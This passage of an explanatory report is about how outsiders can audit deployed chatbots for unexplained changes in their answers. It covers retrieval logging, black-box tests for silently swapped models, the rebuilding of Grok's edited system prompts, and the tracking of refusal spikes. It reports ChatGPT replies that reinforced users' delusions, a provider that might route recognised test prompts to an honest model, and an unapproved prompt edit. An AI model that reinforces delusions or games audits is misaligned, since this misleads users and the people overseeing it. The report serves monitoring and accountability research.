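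Researchers disagree about how much planted material matters. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation, some of them from an earlier NewsGuard report. Only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. Nearly all of those links were in answers to narrow questions about details that major news outlets had not covered. The study concludes that the main problem is a "data void", a topic on which reliable pages are scarce. It also criticises the NewsGuard report for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

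The two accounts are compatible, because a planted page is most likely to reach the model when there is little else to find, but they imply different results in a replay. If planted pages are the cause, deleting them from the saved documents should stop the chatbot from repeating the claim. If the cause is a lack of reliable pages, deletion may only lead to another mistake, and adding a fact check should help more. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that when researchers supplied models with selected fact checks, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

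A later test suggests that chatbots can use web search without high error rates. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about state propaganda to six search-enabled chatbots, which debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results did. The claims and scoring rules differ from those used in 2025, so the test does not show that chatbots have improved. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it has launched its own answer service, NewsGuard AI.

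To find out what search contributed, NewsGuard would have to ask about the same claims with search on and off, count refusals separately, and save the retrieved pages. Asking about the old claims again now would not be enough because, as NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains, fact checks appear after an audit and chatbots begin to cite them.

### An answer can match its sources and still be unjustified

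Suppose the seller of the heart drug posts a page claiming that the drug halves deaths, and the assistant cites the page and raises its answer from 30% to 85%. Every sentence in the reply may match the source, but a seller would be almost as likely to post such a page if the drug did nothing. If the chance of the seller posting it is 90% when the drug works and 85% when it does not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which justifies raising the answer to only 31%.

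Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the sources support the answer and whether the sources deserve trust. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) does this by rating the cited sites and then comparing each statement in a reply with its citations. An assistant that relies on the seller's page would score well on groundedness but badly on source credibility.

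Copies make the problem worse because chatbots seem to treat frequent repetition as a sign of reliability, according to NewsGuard. A better response is to trace the copies to their origin. When researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, according to NPR.

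The evaluator can test for this with saved documents by changing a page's publisher from the seller to a medical journal and keeping the text the same. The answer should rise more for the journal. The experiments on sycophancy found that models respond to a source's reliability when an experimenter states it, but web pages seldom come with an accuracy rate.

A citation also doesn't prove that the page influenced the answer. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. The assistant may have written the claim from memory and attached a link afterwards. Deleting the page and asking again is a better test of influence.

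### What evaluators need to log

Evaluators have to keep these records from the first wave onwards. Metaxa and Engler point out that if no one asks a system a question at the time, nobody can find out later how it would have answered. Nor can anyone find out later which search results it would have retrieved.

| Step | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Every search the model issued, with the time and location | The new model searched for something else |
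| Search | The provider, and the rank, address, title and snippet of each result | A page moved up, moved down or disappeared |
| Fetching | The full text of each page, its publication date and any failed attempts | Someone edited the page, or the site was offline |
| Model input | The exact passages, in order, with the instructions around them | The assistant found the trial, but the software cut out its results |
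| Answer | The full reply, its citations, the model version and the settings | The model changed while the documents stayed the same |

*VistaHop* records most of the search details and whether it reuses cached results. Without the caching information, an evaluator could mistake an old list of results for a fresh search and conclude that the news had not yet reached the search engine.

The log needs more than links, because the page at an address can change. The ranked list should also extend well beyond the pages the assistant read. If the favourable review ranked tenth in March and first in April, a log of only the top three results would make it look like new evidence in April.

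## What can outsiders establish about a deployed service?

An evaluator outside the company can keep only part of such a log. How much they can see depends on whether they buy business access or use the public app.

### Who can see what

| | Provider | Business customer | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights in use | A version name, sometimes with a date | A product name |
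| Instructions | All of its own | The customer's own, but not any that the provider adds | Only what the provider publishes |
| Settings | All | Some | Few, such as a longer reasoning mode |
| Retrieved documents | Whatever it logs | Whatever the customer's own search tool returns | The links in the reply |
| Servers and routing | Whatever it logs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Old versions | Any it has stored | Any the provider has not retired | Rarely any |

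A business customer can get fairly close to a fixed snapshot. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, used the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini, requested by its dated name, for every call. The researchers could not set the temperature because OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models don't allow it.

But the service that a business customer tests through an API may not behave like the one the public uses. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations with ChatGPT, half through the website and half through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who, for example, raised a conspiracy theory or showed signs of mania. Student graders scored ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. ChatGPT-4o's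 harmful score was 1.7 times as high through the API as on the website, while its score for suggesting outside help was about 40 times as high on the website as through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the differences were smaller and in the opposite direction.

OpenAI describes these API models as the ones behind the website. Even if the weights are the same, the website may add its own instructions, safety filters and tools. Each model had only 14 conversations in each setting, but the gap in ChatGPT-4o's harmful score is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An evaluator who tests through the API should therefore also put some of the same questions to the public product by hand.

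### Has the service changed at all?

Outsiders can detect many changes without the provider's help by using black-box tests, which rely only on a system's inputs and outputs. The evaluator compares the service's current replies with replies saved earlier, or with those of a reference model, which is a copy of the published weights that the evaluator runs on their own machine.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem. They gave 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage, to two sources and collected about ten continuations per prompt from each. The test lines up pairs of continuations and counts the positions at which they match. It then calculates

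average match within source A + average match within source B − 2 × average match between A and B

If both sources run the same model in the same way, this measure should be close to zero, because two replies from different sources will match as often as two from the same source. The earlier audit of retrieved documents used the same logic. The evaluator can shuffle the replies between the two sources many times, recalculating each time, to see how large a result chance could produce.

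Zhu, Ye and colleagues reduced the number of requests in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The evaluator sends each of 100 prompts to the service once and to the reference model 100 times. A program scores every reply by how unlikely its words are under the reference model, then ranks the service's reply among the reference replies to the same prompt. If the service runs the reference model, its reply is equally likely to take any rank, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. The prompts come from real conversations, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and send those requests to the reference model.

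The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference model and uses only the first token of each reply. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At the lowest temperature, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the weights. A tied prompt produces both tokens, and even a tiny change can break the tie so that one of them disappears. The evaluator records 50 first tokens for each of five tied prompts and later samples three more for each prompt. If the ties are even, an unchanged model would give the same token all three times on a given prompt in a quarter of checks, but would do so on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

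| Test | Requests to the service per check | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Under $1 per audit | A median of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked versions |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Not reported | 86 to 90% for hidden instructions that disable safeguards, 39 to 64% for 4-bit compression, 5 to 13% for 8-bit compression |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | A changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time |

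Compression here means storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. A watermark is a statistical pattern in text that lets someone identify where the text came from.

The detection figures measure different things, so we can't rank the tests by them. Gao and colleagues report how often their test detected an altered model at a 5% false-alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a simulated provider sent to the altered model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. Chauvin and colleagues use a measure on which guessing would score 50%. On their benchmark, the 2024 test scored 61% at the same cost as their own test, and reaching 88% cost $67 a year.

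All three tests found differences in commercial services. Gao and colleagues checked 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of the 11 differed about as much as a different model would. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Similar redirections may explain two more, and the other five remain unexplained.

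The rank-based test works only for models with published weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. Chauvin and colleagues found tied prompts on about three-quarters of the 131 services they searched, but they had deliberately chosen cheap services. Their method also works best at the lowest temperature, which customers can't set on some leading models.

### What an alarm leaves open

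None of these tests can show whether a changed answer was justified, because they detect changes of any kind, including trivial ones. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the 2024 test flagged one company's version of a Mistral model in every trial. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which would not move the estimate for the heart drug from 30% to 80%. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

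An alarm's date is more useful than the alarm alone because the evaluator can compare it with the date an answer changed. Suppose the evaluator runs the hourly test and also asks the drug question every day. The journal publishes the trial on 2 April, and the alarm goes off on 9 April. The trial is the better explanation if the answer jumps on 3 April, and the update is the better explanation if it jumps on 9 April, although the search tool might have found the trial only that day.

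A month without alarms doesn't rule out a change either. The tests send short prompts through the API, usually without search, so they would miss a new instruction in the public chatbot or a change in its search results.

### Rebuilding Grok's old instructions

To find a cause, an outsider has to vary one part of the system and keep the rest the same. The New York Times did this in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X.

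Grok's public answers changed over time, sometimes soon after Musk complained about them. New England Public Media (2025) describes a user asking Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and Grok then named low fertility rates. The timing suggests that Musk's complaint led to the change, but a live service's answers can change for several reasons at once. In July 2025, xAI edited Grok's instructions several times and also released a new model, Grok 4.

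The Times therefore recreated the older versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the model behind the API stays the same, any difference between two sets of answers beyond noise must come from the system prompts. Changes in the news can't explain it, because the reporters can run a May prompt and a July prompt on the same afternoon.

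The answers moved in both directions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a Times passage reporting that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A single average would have hidden much of this change, because answers to at least 21 questions moved right and answers to about 14 moved left. The change was not steady either. After Grok praised Hitler in early July, xAI changed its instructions. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, this first update moved the answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed it within days.

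One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt from 6 July, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it said data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. That instruction is not evidence about violence, so the change in its answer is drift.

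Other edits may have affected how Grok weighs evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok had new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Under Bayes' rule, a less reliable source justifies a smaller update, so this instruction could make Grok respond less to the next news report even if its current answers stayed the same.

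An experiment provides strong evidence that the instructions caused these shifts. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions, also gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. But the result applies to the model behind the API. On X, Grok may also draw on posts and search results, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The method also depends on a complete archive of prompts. In May 2025, an xAI employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval, and an edit like that might never reach an archive.

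The experiment also requires a model that still runs. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used the same scripts and grader to compare Grok 3's stance on abortion in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's in July. Nobody could query Grok 3 by July, so the comparison relied on conversations the researcher had saved in February. These were enough to measure a change, but the researcher could no longer give Grok 3 new instructions to find out why it had answered as it did.

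### Did news events cause the refusals?

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that tracks which topics models refuse to discuss. It asks each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and records the refusals. It queries GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks, and OpenAI's separate moderation filter every week. The researchers use the same version of each page every time, so edits to Wikipedia can't cause a change in the results.

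Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have responded to pressure over the war in Gaza. The evidence for this is weak, because a topic has about ten pages and the rise is therefore roughly four more refusals. AI Watchman also tests the models on each page only once per round, and GPT-4.1 was the least consistent model, with about 5.5% of pages refused in some rounds but not in others.

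The researchers looked more closely at abortion. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on that topic rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. They then asked GPT-4.1 to repeat four pages 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
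| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused before | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

These repeats make it likely that GPT-4.1 really changed. If it had always refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75% of the time, the chance of no refusals in three earlier rounds would have been only 1.6%. The evidence for a change in GPT-5 is weaker, because the rise in its refusal rate came from two pages, and Metaxa and Engler report that the rate returned to the baseline a week later.

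Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about the cause. Texas legislators were debating a bill against abortion medication that week and passed it on 3 September, but OpenAI announced no change. People who search the news after a spike can find a matching event for almost any of them. To test for a link, the researchers would have to name topics and dates in advance and check whether refusals rise more for those than for others.

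Metaxa, who worked on AI Watchman, and Engler now recommend that monitors repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 20 repeats, one round of AI Watchman would take about 62,000 requests per model, and a round without repeats already takes about ten days. Monitors could make fewer requests by repeating prompts only for pages whose results have changed and for a random sample of the others as controls.

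### One name, opposite behaviour

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change under a single model name. They compared their API conversations from early October 2025 with mid-August conversations from the SpiralBench benchmark that began with the same 14 prompts. ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but the balance had reversed by October.

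ChatGPT-4o, the control, scored about the same in both months. A change in the simulated user or the grader would probably have affected both models, so it is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain. A dated version of GPT-5 graded these conversations, but when people graded the October ones, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by only about 2.6 to one.

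The researchers could establish that the service had changed, but not why. They present the result as a change under the same model and version, which overstates the finding. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name they used, "gpt-5-chat-latest", points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so a switch to a new snapshot is the most likely explanation. OpenAI could also have changed the instructions or the filters. Whatever the cause, the new behaviour was probably better for users, but it still counts as drift because no new evidence in the conversations accounts for it.

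### Faults that only the provider could trace

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers were getting worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that this looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic then found three separate faults in its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had identified the causes and put fixes in place. It declared the incident over on 17 September.

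Chauvin and colleagues note that the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and that nobody detected them for weeks. An evaluator could easily miss a fault like this. If affected requests gave figures for the heart drug that were 20 points too low, the average would fall by 16% of 20, or 3.2 points, but an evaluator who asks the question 20 times per wave can reliably detect only changes of about 9 points or more. Looking at the individual answers might help more than the average, because about three of the 20 would be unusually low.

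Anthropic could establish the cause much more easily than any outsider because it could inspect its own servers and software. Outsiders can check whether the answers improved after the fixes, but they have to trust the company on the rest, including its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, welcomed the detail in Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share so much about its infrastructure and made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problem.

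### When there is no single system to test

All of these methods assume that everyone who asks at a given moment uses the same system. Memory features make that less true. Metaxa and Engler trace the shift to 2024, when OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others followed. Two people who ask about the heart drug in the same minute may now get different answers because the software has added different histories to their questions.

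Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using new accounts and temporary chats. That makes the results easier to compare, but regular users seldom use the system under those conditions. The researchers suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but could not test this.

An evaluator can use scripted accounts to test whether a user's history affects the service's answers. For example, they could set up 40 accounts and, for several weeks, use half as a cautious nurse and half as an investor in a company that makes a particular drug. If the two groups then get different estimates for that drug, their histories are the likely cause. Repeating the same scripts on new accounts in each wave of testing keeps the comparison fair, although an update to the memory software could change which details it stores.

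Memory also affects what counts as evidence. If a user pasted the trial's results into a chat in March, a higher answer in April may be justified only for that user. An evaluator who sees only the April chat would find no reason for the change.

A system that keeps learning after release, by adjusting its weights as people use it, would be harder still to test. Asking the drug question 20 times could change the answer, so the repeats would no longer measure the noise floor. Facts from one person's conversation could also influence the answers others receive, so no outsider could list the evidence the system had received. When memory belongs to one account, the evaluator can compare accounts that ask every day with accounts that ask only at the start and the end, but this doesn't work for weights that all users share. The provider would have to save a frozen copy at regular intervals and let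 evaluators question it.

### Which disclosures would help most?

Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers need to question AI systems continuously, not just in occasional audits. They want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to build shared monitoring systems. They also want the US National Science Foundation to fund such work, and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they study.

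Another obstacle, raised in the NIST report on monitoring deployed systems, is that developers, hosts and providers may each have only part of the information. One company's promise of openness will then leave gaps. For instance, when a business builds a heart-health assistant on another company's model, the business knows the instructions it wrote, and the model's developer knows when the weights changed. An evaluator needs both records, with matching dates.

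Four kinds of disclosure would help most with a question like the one about the heart drug.

| Disclosure | What an outsider could do with it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| A version identifier on every reply that changes with the weights, instructions or settings | Date each change and compare answers on either side of it | Rivals could follow the company's tests and releases |
| A dated history of system prompts | Repeat the Grok experiment on other products | People could study the safeguards in order to evade them |
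| Retrieval logs | Check whether the trial reached the assistant, then replay the saved documents | Logs contain users' private questions and publishers' text |
| Continued access to old versions | Give the March model the April evidence | Old models occupy expensive processors and may have known weaknesses |

These objections are reasonable, but companies may also have other reasons for secrecy. Metaxa and Engler think that AI companies, like the social media companies that have limited researchers' access to data, have an incentive to avoid openness because it makes public criticism easier. They argue that companies would also gain from openness, since good evidence can bring praise as well as criticism and would help them improve their products.

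Providers could partly address some of these objections. Logs from an evaluator's own test accounts would contain nobody else's questions. A provider could give approved researchers a confidential copy of the prompts, or publish them with the most sensitive safeguards removed but the date of every edit left in. It could also keep old versions offline and run one for a few days when an evaluator has a specific test. Version identifiers are probably the easiest of the four to provide, because they don't reveal what changed. Access to old versions is the most useful to an evaluator, because it allows new experiments, such as the exchange test.
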